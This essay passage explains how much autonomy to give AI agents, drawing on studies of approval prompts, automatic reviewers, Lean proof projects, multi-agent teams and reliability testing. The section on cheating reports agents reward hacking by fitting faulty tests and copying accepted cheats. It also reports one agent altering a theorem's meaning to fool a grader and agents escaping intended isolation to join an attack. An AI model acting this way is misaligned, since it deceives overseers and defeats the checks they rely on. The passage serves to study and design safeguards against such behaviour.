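The testers worked in a prepared environment and had nothing of their own at risk, so people guarding their own servers might do better. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing manual approval with automatic screening. Even if real users caught such commands three times as often as the testers did, they would miss more than half of them.

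Developers describe similar habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skim and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher. Most (77%) looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. One interviewee complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster.

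Reading an approval prompt may not help the user much. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. The same paper analysed 290 problem reports and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

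An experiment with people outside the software industry gives reason to doubt that fewer prompts would solve the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

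- One group approved or refused every action, and blocked 60% of the seven.
- In a second group, a model let eight actions through and passed the other ten to the participant. It flagged all seven that went too far, but participants blocked only 54% of them.
- A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money, and blocked 40%.

The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules and so put off most of the decisions. When prompted, participants approved two thirds of the actions that went too far. Yan assigned some of this group separately from the original random draw, which weakens the comparison. The definition of overreach is also strict, since it includes a phone call to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone approved and many people would welcome. Even so, the second group's result shows that a perfect filter doesn't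 guarantee a good decision. A person may approve a flagged action because it seems useful, without considering whether they had asked for it.

### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, the February 2026 study of how long Claude Code works alone, also compared new users with experienced ones. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's instruction and the agent's stop.)

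Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, since a user who is asked about every action can refuse without interrupting. But experienced users may also take on harder tasks, and people who stay for 750 sessions were perhaps more trusting from the start. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), while 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

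The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its stops, the agent offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it sought approval before an action.

Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People had some involvement in 87% of the tool calls that customers' agents made on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex. Claude classified the calls and tended to overstate human involvement, so the true shares are probably lower.

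Later data suggest that people have given agents more autonomy. Anthropic reports that by August, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that skips permission prompts. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions, mostly from Claude Code, from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. In the data up to September, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted almost an hour or more. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns but objected to the agent's output in 45.7%, so most correction came after the agent had stopped. Baumann and colleagues also found that agents rarely ask for clarification. This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic, because agents' questions can be rare and still outnumber interruptions.

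Live supervision gets harder when one person runs several agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one week of June 2026, 29% of OpenAI employees who used Codex had five or more agents running at once at some point. Employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work per day, or about three agents working around the clock, which is more than anyone can read as it happens. OpenAI's staff are unusual, though, and about two thirds of outside users never ran two agents at once that week.

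### When a review is worth its cost

A review pays for itself if the losses it prevents are greater than its cost:

failure probability × loss per failure × detection rate > cost of review

Suppose an agent's action fails 2% of the time, a reviewer catches 70% of the failures, and each review costs $4 in reviewer time. If a failure costs $500, the review prevents an average loss of 0.02 × $500 × 0.7 = $7, which is more than the review costs. If a failure costs $50, the review prevents an average loss of only 70 cents. The review pays for itself when a failure costs more than about $286.

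The detection rate matters as much as the other terms. At the 13.6% that Anthropic measured, the break-even loss rises to about $1,470, and at 5% it is $4,000. A hasty click costs less than $4, so it may still be worth making by this rule, but at a 5% detection rate it misses 95% of the failures. The system can therefore remain unsafe even when a check is worth its price.

The formula leaves out the good work that a reviewer sometimes rejects and the effort of redoing the bad work that the reviewer catches, both of which make review less attractive. The formula also treats the detection rate as fixed, although extra approval prompts seem to lower it. Asking a person to approve 50 harmless actions may therefore make them less likely to catch the harmful one that follows.

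*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a three-stage gate that asks a person only about risky actions. Code first blocks any action on a forbidden list, then allows those on a list of harmless ones, and sends the rest to a person. Engineers sort actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo it. Delayed deletion and backups therefore save reviewers' time as well as data. If a restore takes ten minutes, the loss from a bad deletion may fall from $500 to $50, and a $4 review may no longer be worthwhile.

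### Automatic checks

A program can check every action without getting tired. Automatic checks differ in how much a pass reveals about whether the work is right.

The strongest automatic check is a proof checker, such as Lean, which verifies every logical step of a mathematical proof. If an agent writes a program together with a proof that it meets a written specification, the checker can confirm this for every input the specification covers, however unreliable the agent is. But the checker can't confirm that the specification describes what its author wanted. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires that the output be in ascending order, but its author forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the proof is valid. Many jobs have no such specification, since nobody can define,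 for example, a helpful reply to a customer in logical terms.

Tests are weaker because they run a program only on chosen inputs. They can also contain the same mistake as the program. If an agent thinks the shop's 30-day refund limit runs from the order date instead of the delivery date, and it writes both the code and the tests, both will use the wrong date and every test will pass. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers, some of whom treated passing tests as a guarantee of correct code. One would stop reading the code entirely if people took full responsibility for the test cases. Taking that responsibility is demanding, but checking that a test counts from the delivery date is often easier than finding the same error in a long program.

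Code can reliably enforce rules about which actions an agent may take, though a permitted action may still be wrong. For example, a refund tool can always block a second payment for the same order, but it can't verify a customer's claim that a kettle was cracked.

The code must also recognize which actions a rule covers. Yan built a program in which a language model sorted software tools into categories such as spending or deleting, so that a user's rules could apply to them. In simulated bans on each category, 14% of the tools that should have been blocked got through. Users can also write rules that are too broad. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its internal users let their coding agent run any command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything a program can do.

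A second language model can judge actions that no rule anticipates. In *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a comparison of five commercial agents, such a reviewer was often the only alternative to constant prompts, and users had little control over it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes OpenAI's version for Codex. The agent works in a sandbox, and a separate model reviews only requests to act outside it. In a typical set of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved all but seven of the other 720. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, so a person had to deal with three interruptions instead of 720.

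The reviewer rejected 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went too far, for example by weakening security settings or doing something irreversible. It missed about one in ten, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee. It checks only whether an action is dangerous, so it would not flag a refund program for counting from the wrong date.

In Anthropic's study, its classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while human testers blocked 13.6%. Using both would have raised the rate to just under 90%, because the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed, so the two tended to miss the same commands.

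Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. These are not failure rates for ordinary use, because the sample included only flagged sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

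Overlapping errors are a particular problem when the judge is the same model as the agent, or a closely related one. Suppose an agent is wrong in 2% of cases and a judge catches 90% of its errors. If the judge's misses are independent of what caused the error, 0.2% of cases end in an uncaught mistake. But if half of the errors come from a misunderstanding that the judge shares, and it catches none of those and 90% of the rest, 1.1% of cases end in an uncaught mistake. Another company's model may share fewer misunderstandings, though models trained on similar text could still have many in common. An engineer can measure the overlap by testing the judge on the agent's known mistakes.

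Despite its classifier's results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The cost rule supports this when the possible loss is large, but only if such reviews are rare enough for people to read what they approve.

### Asking for help when unsure

Engineers often instruct an agent to ask a person whenever it is unsure. How well this works is limited by the agent's discrimination, which is its ability to give lower confidence to tasks it will fail than to tasks it will complete.

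Suppose an agent handles 1,000 requests, would fail 100 of them without help, and asks for help with the 200 it is least confident about. Those 200 would include about 20 of the failures if its confidence were unrelated to whether it succeeds, and all 100 if its confidence discriminated perfectly between successes and failures. GPT-5.5 scored between 0.7 and 0.8 for discrimination in the Princeton group's tests. At 0.75, the 200 would include roughly half of the failures, assuming that confidence follows a bell curve of the same width for successes and failures. The agent would then ask about 150 unnecessary questions and make about 50 mistakes without asking for help.

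Better calibration wouldn't help with this, because an agent that lowers every estimate by ten points still ranks the same tasks lowest.

Human review is more efficient when the agent can tell, even imperfectly, which requests it is likely to fail. In this example, the agent would have failed a quarter of the requests it asks about and about 6% of the rest. If a review costs $4 and catches 70% of failures, reviewing the first group is worthwhile when a failure costs more than $23. For the rest, the threshold is $91. A $500 payment is therefore worth reviewing even when the agent expresses no doubt.

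Anthropic found that Claude Code asks more questions on complex tasks. This is weak evidence that the agent asks about the right tasks, because the study didn't measure whether it would have failed them without asking. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. Engineers can add triggers that don't depend on the agent's confidence. For example, code can call a clerk when a refund exceeds $100, when the date the customer gives doesn't match the delivery record, or when the same tool call has failed three times.

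## Where high autonomy has worked, and why

People review an agent's work because tests, coded rules and second models all let some errors through. A proof checker such as Lean lets through almost none, provided it is checking the right statement. With this kind of check, agents have worked for days with very little human direction and produced far more than anyone could have supervised step by step.

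### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Formalizing a proof like this means rewriting it in a language such as Lean and spelling out every step that a human reader would fill in. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard has led an effort to formalize a proof of the theorem at Imperial College London since 2024, with funding until 2029.

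In September 2026 Anthropic released a complete formalization that dozens of its agents had written between August 7 and 17. The agents used an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 and produced 13 million lines of Lean containing 29,511 theorems.

According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. The researcher Tianyi Peng occasionally set priorities, such as asking for a particular theorem soon. But the agents relied heavily on earlier human work. They followed a simplified version of Wiles's proof that mathematicians had published in the 1990s, built on Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, and adapted 106 files from two projects, one of them Buzzard's. They knew from the start that the theorem was true and roughly how to prove it.

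Their first attempts failed because they lost track of the project and stopped cooperating. The work succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform from Peng's group at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia research lab, describes Prove2Me as a single tree of all the statements, linked by their proofs. An agent could split a hard theorem into smaller ones, and any other agent could pick up a piece that was ready. To prove a theorem, an agent needed only the statements below it, not their proofs, so many agents could work at once without remembering the whole project.

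Other agents usually checked that a new statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. On the last day, a false lemma passed one review because the reviewing agent had argued a case instead of calculating it. Another agent did the calculation and found a counterexample. Agents could have wasted days trying to prove the lemma, though it could not have corrupted the result because Lean would have rejected every proof of it.

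Prove2Me checked each proof separately and assumed that the statements the proof relied on were true. By itself, this would allow two theorems to be proved from each other. Anthropic's team therefore recompiled everything outside the platform, then built it as a single project that would fail if any proof was missing or relied on an extra assumption. A second checker, written independently of Lean's own, also accepted the proof. Buzzard compiled the code and ran the standard checking tool himself, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Anthropic's commercial interest therefore hardly affects the evidence that the proof is correct, but it matters more for the company's account of how little its staff intervened, which can't be confirmed from the proof.

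Anthropic later repeated the experiment without Prove2Me or a researcher to steer the agents. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how a team of 1,000 agents proved the theorem in 28.7 hours. One lead agent assigned work to 999 helpers, and they shared notes through an ordinary database. The team used a third as many output tokens as the first team and wrote a proof one seventh as long. But Anthropic also gave it 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence outline of the proof, and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved, so the improvement can't all be due to a better model or a larger team.

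Lean checks only whether a proof is valid. Anthropic asked Claude to assess the original proof, and Claude reported that about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeated one from another file. An update to Lean and Mathlib changed 26% of the proof files, and most of those needed individual repair. Such repetition and repairs matter little for a proof that has to work once, but they would be a serious problem in software that people have to maintain.

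### Finite simple groups and software libraries

Axiom Math reports in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce a 43.1-million-line Lean version of the proof that classifies the finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the classification is a complete list of them. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

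People seem to have played a larger part here than in the Fermat project. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 contributors. They also publish the blueprint that the agents received at the start, a map of statements from published papers and books, organized around milestones. Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks each logical step, determined whether a proof was correct.

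This check was stricter than the human refereeing before it. The project found 34 noteworthy departures from the published record and many minor errors. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification. Cook (2026) notes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. Axiom had to prove it another way.

A Lean statement can differ from what its author meant, as the specification for the sorting program did. In Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, though it would reject any proof of it. The classification is much harder to check by eye, because its meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions.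 Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 groups on the list that belong to no family.

Buzzard considers Axiom's proof the best evidence that the statement is right. If a mistaken definition had left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and have no proof. But this reasoning doesn't rule out a definition that accidentally admitted too many groups, since that would make the theorem easier to prove.

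Other projects have the same weakness. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard writes that in about 38 of the 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

Anthropic and its partner Theorem have used the same method on ordinary programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after patching bugs it had found. For comparison, verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Proving properties of many libraries divides easily because each library's proof can be written without waiting for the others. A proof checker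 can again verify that each proof is valid, but someone has to choose which properties are worth proving. For example, one proof shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but it doesn't cover larger inputs or show that the programs compute the right answer.

### What made close supervision unnecessary

These projects could tolerate unreliable agents because a wrong attempt had no lasting effect. Kleppmann (2025) had already made the general argument in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense, because the proof checker rejects the invalid proof and the model has to try again.

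This depends on the check being almost exact. Suppose each attempt is right with probability p, the check accepts every right attempt, and it also accepts a wrong one with probability f. If the agent keeps trying until the check accepts something, then

share of accepted results that are wrong = (1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f)

Suppose an agent is right only 10% of the time and retries until a check accepts its result. With a perfect check (f = 0), everything it delivers is correct, after ten attempts on average. If the check misses 1% of wrong attempts, about 8% of the accepted results are wrong. If it misses 10%, 47% are wrong, because each retry gives the agent another chance to produce an error that the check misses.

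Failed attempts also have to do little harm. The Fermat project used about six billion output tokens, which is expensive, but a failed attempt wasted only computing time and sometimes produced usable pieces. About 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate, came from the early failed attempts.

The failures also have to stay inside the project. A wrong lemma harms nobody. Anthropic also ran the 1,000 agents in sandboxes without internet access, and a classifier checked every command and file edit before it took effect. But isolation can fail. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing those agents in July 2026 and had meant to keep them isolated.

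Under all three conditions, having a person approve each step would have slowed the Fermat project down without making the proof more certain. An engineer could not have set the schedule beforehand either. Even the agents' own plan, on the morning of the fifth day, allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major theorem that they finished that evening.

### Ordinary software and office work

Some large software projects come close to meeting these conditions. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes 16 agents that wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. They worked on shared code without active human intervention. After nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 in model costs, they had produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux operating system for three types of processor. A failed build harms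 nobody, and the agents could try again for about $10 per session. But building Linux was not an exact check, because a compiler that can do it may still mistranslate some other program.

Anthropic recommends long autonomous runs for similar work, such as translating old scientific software into a modern language or debugging a program against a version known to be right. In both cases, the existing program provides the correct answers, so the agent can check thousands of results without a person judging any of them.

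Most business software has no such reference. An agent adding gift cards to a shop can work in a sandbox and retry easily, but its tests won't show whether customers understand the checkout page or whether the next engineer can follow the code. This is a reason to let the agent run for hours and to review the result before it goes live.

In Anthropic's customer story *Working at the frontier*, Silas Alberti of Cognition, which makes Devin, says that models were not ready for hours of unattended work in the company's first year, but that Claude Fable 5 is. Alberti expects that within a year or two, 90% of agent sessions will begin without a request, with the agent finding a problem and sending someone a fix. That person could still reject the fix. The story is advertising for Claude and gives no failure rate.

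An agent that answers a company's suppliers by email meets none of the three conditions. No program can tell whether a reply is right, the supplier will already have read the first reply if the agent sends a second, and a careless promise may bind the company. People also had to grade Epoch AI's tasks, and no model met the standard for staff on them.

An engineer can still separate the parts that meet the conditions. Suppose an agent copies 10,000 scanned invoices into a draft ledger. Code can check that the items on each invoice add up to its total, which catches most misread amounts, and the agent can redo any invoice that fails. This check won't detect an invoice assigned to the wrong supplier. The agent could run all night on this job, but someone should compare the supplier names with the purchase orders before the company pays.

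### One agent or a team

All the largest projects used teams of agents, but this design has drawbacks. In June 2025, two companies gave opposite advice about using it. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a team in which an orchestrator directs subagents that search in parallel. A team with Claude Opus 4 as orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent on the company's internal research test. It did especially well on questions that split into separate searches, such as finding the board members of every large American technology company.

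The team also used far more tokens. Anthropic reports that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a web-search test, token use alone explained 80% of the differences in performance. A single agent allowed as many tokens as the team might therefore have closed part of the gap.

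Cognition's *Don't Build Multi-Agents* argues that subagents make decisions the others can't see. In its example, subagents have to copy the mobile game Flappy Bird. One builds a background in the style of Super Mario, another builds a bird that doesn't match, and a final agent has to combine the two. Cognition recommends a single agent that keeps the whole history of its decisions, summarized when it grows too long.

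The companies disagree less than the titles suggest, because they were considering different kinds of work. Two agents rarely interfere with each other when they read different web pages, but they can easily make incompatible assumptions when they write parts of one program. Anthropic itself said that most programming offers fewer opportunities for parallel work than research does.

The Fermat project avoided the problem Cognition raised because a theorem's statement in Lean records everything that other agents need to know about it, so two agents can't rely on different versions of what it says. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) makes a similar point about teams of agents in general. Agents work together efficiently when they treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but have trouble when they must deal with one another as independent,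 long-lived peers.

A controlled comparison supports choosing an agent design to suit the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (December 2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues tested single agents and four kinds of team in 180 configurations, using models from three companies. They gave every design the same tools and a similar token budget, so a team couldn't do better just by using more tokens.

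- On financial analysis, where agents could study revenue, costs and market data separately, a team with a central coordinator did 80.9% better than a single agent.
- On web research, a team whose members talked directly to one another did 9.2% better, while a centrally coordinated one gained only 0.2%.
- On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step changes the materials left for the next, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%.

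Coordination uses up part of the token budget. A centrally coordinated team took about 28 turns per task on average and a single agent about seven, so each of the team's turns had fewer tokens. Teams also tended to help little or not at all once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. Models have improved greatly since 2025, so a single agent may now be the better choice for many jobs that once justified a team.

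However, these were short tasks with fixed budgets, so they don't show how a single agent would have done on 29,511 theorems. At that scale, a team can finish in days work that might take one agent months. Large teams also run into practical limits. When Anthropic ran 100 agents on one machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

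### Cheating that spreads

Agents that read one another's work can also copy bad behavior, such as reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round in which it submitted work.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents that followed these rules either handed in a right solution and accepted the failed test, or pointed out that the test was wrong. Agents that cheated wrote code to return the wrong answer that the test expected.

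Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when their instructions included that sentence, compared with only 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and instructions without it.

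After a cheat had appeared in the record with the label "accepted", 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because agents were more likely to see a cheat on problems where cheating was easy. A later experiment avoided this by planting zero, one or three accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
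|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect is still very large, but not universal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. It was the only Anthropic model Vaid tested, and Vaid cites another study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

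Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. A line stating that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. One likely reason agents still copied is that even a rejected cheat shows them how to pass a test that no honest solution can pass.

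Warnings worked better when they came before a cheat was marked as accepted. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one already marked as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbors, one planted cheater led 30% of the others to cheat within three further rounds. Warnings from honest agents kept this to 12%.

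Cheating sometimes carried over to new work. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to that of agents with an empty record. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Handing new work to a fresh agent may therefore be a simple safeguard.

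Every task in the study was a programming problem with a faulty test that honest work could never pass. Ordinary jobs usually offer an honest way to succeed, so agents may have less reason to copy a cheat. Evidence from real incidents is also mixed. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that agents in one case probably found the message board that spread bad behavior only because they were already looking for ways to cheat.

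### When agents build on accepted work

A wrong result does more damage when other agents build on it. An agent working alone that misreads an invoice produces one wrong invoice, but if an agent writes a shared function that counts a shop's refund period from the wrong date, every agent that uses the function repeats the mistake. Those agents' own tests may still pass, and correcting the function later can mean redoing all their work.

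The Fermat proof shows how strict the check has to be. Suppose each of its 29,511 theorems had an independent 0.01% chance of being wrong even after passing the check. The chance of at least one wrong theorem would be 1 − 0.9999^29,511, or about 95%. A check that lets through one wrong result in 10,000 would be excellent for separate invoices, but a long chain of reasoning that passed it would very likely contain a wrong step.

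Even a proof checker is only as reliable as the software around it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a Google DeepMind experiment with 100 agents in which one agent discovered that it could change what a theorem meant without the grader detecting it. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, so other agents looking for good techniques found fake proofs there. According to tbreak, the agents had solved 37 problems honestly before this and then "solved" the remaining 34 in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected by auditing the fakes or warning others, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

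Anthropic's final check on the Fermat proof guards against this kind of substitution by comparing the proved statement with a separate reference copy. Most software has no reference copy, so a team of agents needs other protection. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and giving honest agents a way to warn the team before the work is accepted. Deleting rejected work from the shared record might also help, but Vaid has not tested this.

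## Choosing the degree of autonomy from test results

Few jobs have a check as strict as the Lean proof checker, so an engineering team usually has to decide how much to let an agent do after watching it handle a limited number of requests. Because a short record without failures is weaker evidence than it seems, the team needs to decide before testing what results would justify each new permission.

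### Setting the floors

Suppose the online shop wants an agent to handle refunds, and its refund tool already limits each payment to $100. The engineers first write down which requests the agent will handle and the worst mistake it could make despite that limit. The worst mistake might be sending one customer's address and order history to another, which nobody can undo.

They then set reliability floors. A reliability floor is a minimum test result, set before testing, that an agent must reach before it is deployed. If the shop handles 2,000 refunds a month, a wrong one costs $40 on average, and the owner will accept losses of $800 a month, the agent can get 20 refunds wrong, or 1%. The full set of floors might look like this:

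| Test | Floor |
|---|---|
| Ordinary refund requests | Under 1% handled wrongly, with 95% confidence |
| Reworded requests and simulated tool faults | Under 3% handled wrongly, with 95% confidence |
| Requests outside its job, such as legal threats | At least 95% passed to a clerk |
| Every run | No customer's data shown to anyone else |

The agent has to meet all four requirements, so an excellent record on refunds can't make up for a leaked address. Setting the requirements before testing also matters, because a team that sees a 97% result first, with a launch date approaching, can easily persuade itself that 97% was always good enough.

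Rabanser and colleagues recommend that an agent meet minimum thresholds of this kind before a company moves it from a sandboxed pilot to live work, much as aviation systems need certification before they enter service. They argue that requirements should rise with autonomy and depend on the job. A customer-service agent might need minimum scores for consistency and predictability, while a coding agent might face stricter rules about destructive actions. They don't propose specific numbers, and they warn that teams can game reliability metrics and that a company could use good scores to justify launching too early.

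### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the agent handles n test requests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes n test runs without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. This is called the "rule of three", and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. By this rule, 300 clean runs support a reliability of 99%, and about 3,000 support 99.9%. Ten clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of 26%.

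A good agent can easily fail such a test. An agent that gets 99.5% of requests right fails half as often as the shop's 99% floor allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. The shop can plan a longer test that tolerates some failures. To support 99% reliability, the test needs 473 runs if it allows one failure, or 628 if it allows two. An agent that is right 99.9% of the time passes the 300-run test 74% of the time and the 628-run test 97% of the time.

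The team also can't keep repeating the test until the agent passes. An agent with a 1% failure rate has a 5% chance of passing the 300-run test. If the engineers adjust the prompt ten times without making the agent more reliable and run a new test each time, the chance that at least one version passes is about 40%. They should therefore keep a separate set of requests for the final test and count every attempt at it.

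Testing alone is not a practical way to show that a failure is very rare. Rabanser and colleagues cite an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and demonstrating it through testing would take three billion hours without a catastrophe. Even a shop that wants fewer than one leaked address per 100,000 requests would need 300,000 runs without a leak. The shop is better off limiting the agent's tools to the records of the customer who is writing, so that testing only has to confirm that the restriction works.

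### When 300 runs count for less

**Correlated failures.** If the 300 runs consist of 30 requests repeated ten times each, they are not independent, as METR's repeated runs showed. If the agent always does the same thing with the same request, the shop has really tested only 30 requests, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10%. A rough correction for partial agreement is

effective number of runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

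where m is the number of runs per request and ρ is the correlation between them, from 0 to 1. With ten runs per request and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs are worth about 55, and the bound is about 5.5%. To estimate the overall failure rate, the shop should run 300 different requests once each. It still needs repeated runs of some requests to measure consistency.

A run that looks clean may contain an unnoticed error. If reviewers catch a share d of the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after n apparently clean runs becomes roughly 3/(d × n). With reviewers who catch half, 300 such runs support a failure rate below 2%, compared with 1% if reviewers caught every failure. If they caught only 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, the bound would be over 7%.

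**Changed inputs.** The bound applies only to the mix of requests in the test. If the shop tests the agent on last year's messages and then starts selling gift cards, the agent might mishandle every gift card request. If it does, and these requests grow to 5% of the total, it will fail at least 5% of the time, even though the original test was sound. Rewording requests, renaming data fields and simulating faults can reveal some of these weaknesses before launch. The shop should report these results separately from ordinary runs, because a combined failure rate would describe a mix of requests that the shop will never receive.

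**Model updates.** A new model may fail on requests that the old one handled well, so the count of clean runs restarts from zero for all decisions made by the model. Tests of ordinary code, such as the $100 limit, remain valid.

The shop should therefore retest whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the tools, and before it adds a permission or a new kind of request. Rabanser and colleagues also recommend retesting at regular intervals, since the data and software around an agent can change without the team knowing.

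### From suggestions to unattended refunds

An agent that has passed its simulated tests can start by only suggesting refunds to a clerk. This provides evidence with little extra work, because the requests are real and the clerk has to decide them anyway. The clerk should decide some of them before seeing the suggestion, because otherwise a high approval rate may only mean that the clerk is approving suggestions without checking them.

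The shop can then widen the agent's permissions one type of action at a time, starting with the easiest to undo:

| New permission | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|
| Add notes to an order | 100 suggestions with no serious error |
| Pay refunds of up to $20 | 300 clean suggestions for refunds of that size |
| Pay refunds of up to $100 | 300 clean suggestions for larger refunds, and a good record on small ones |
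| Change a customer's bank details | None, because this stays with a clerk |

A good record on one type of action is weak evidence of reliability on another, since refund claims for $90 may attract more fraud than claims for $15. While the agent pays the small refunds, clerks keep deciding the larger ones, and their decisions provide the evidence for the next step in autonomy.

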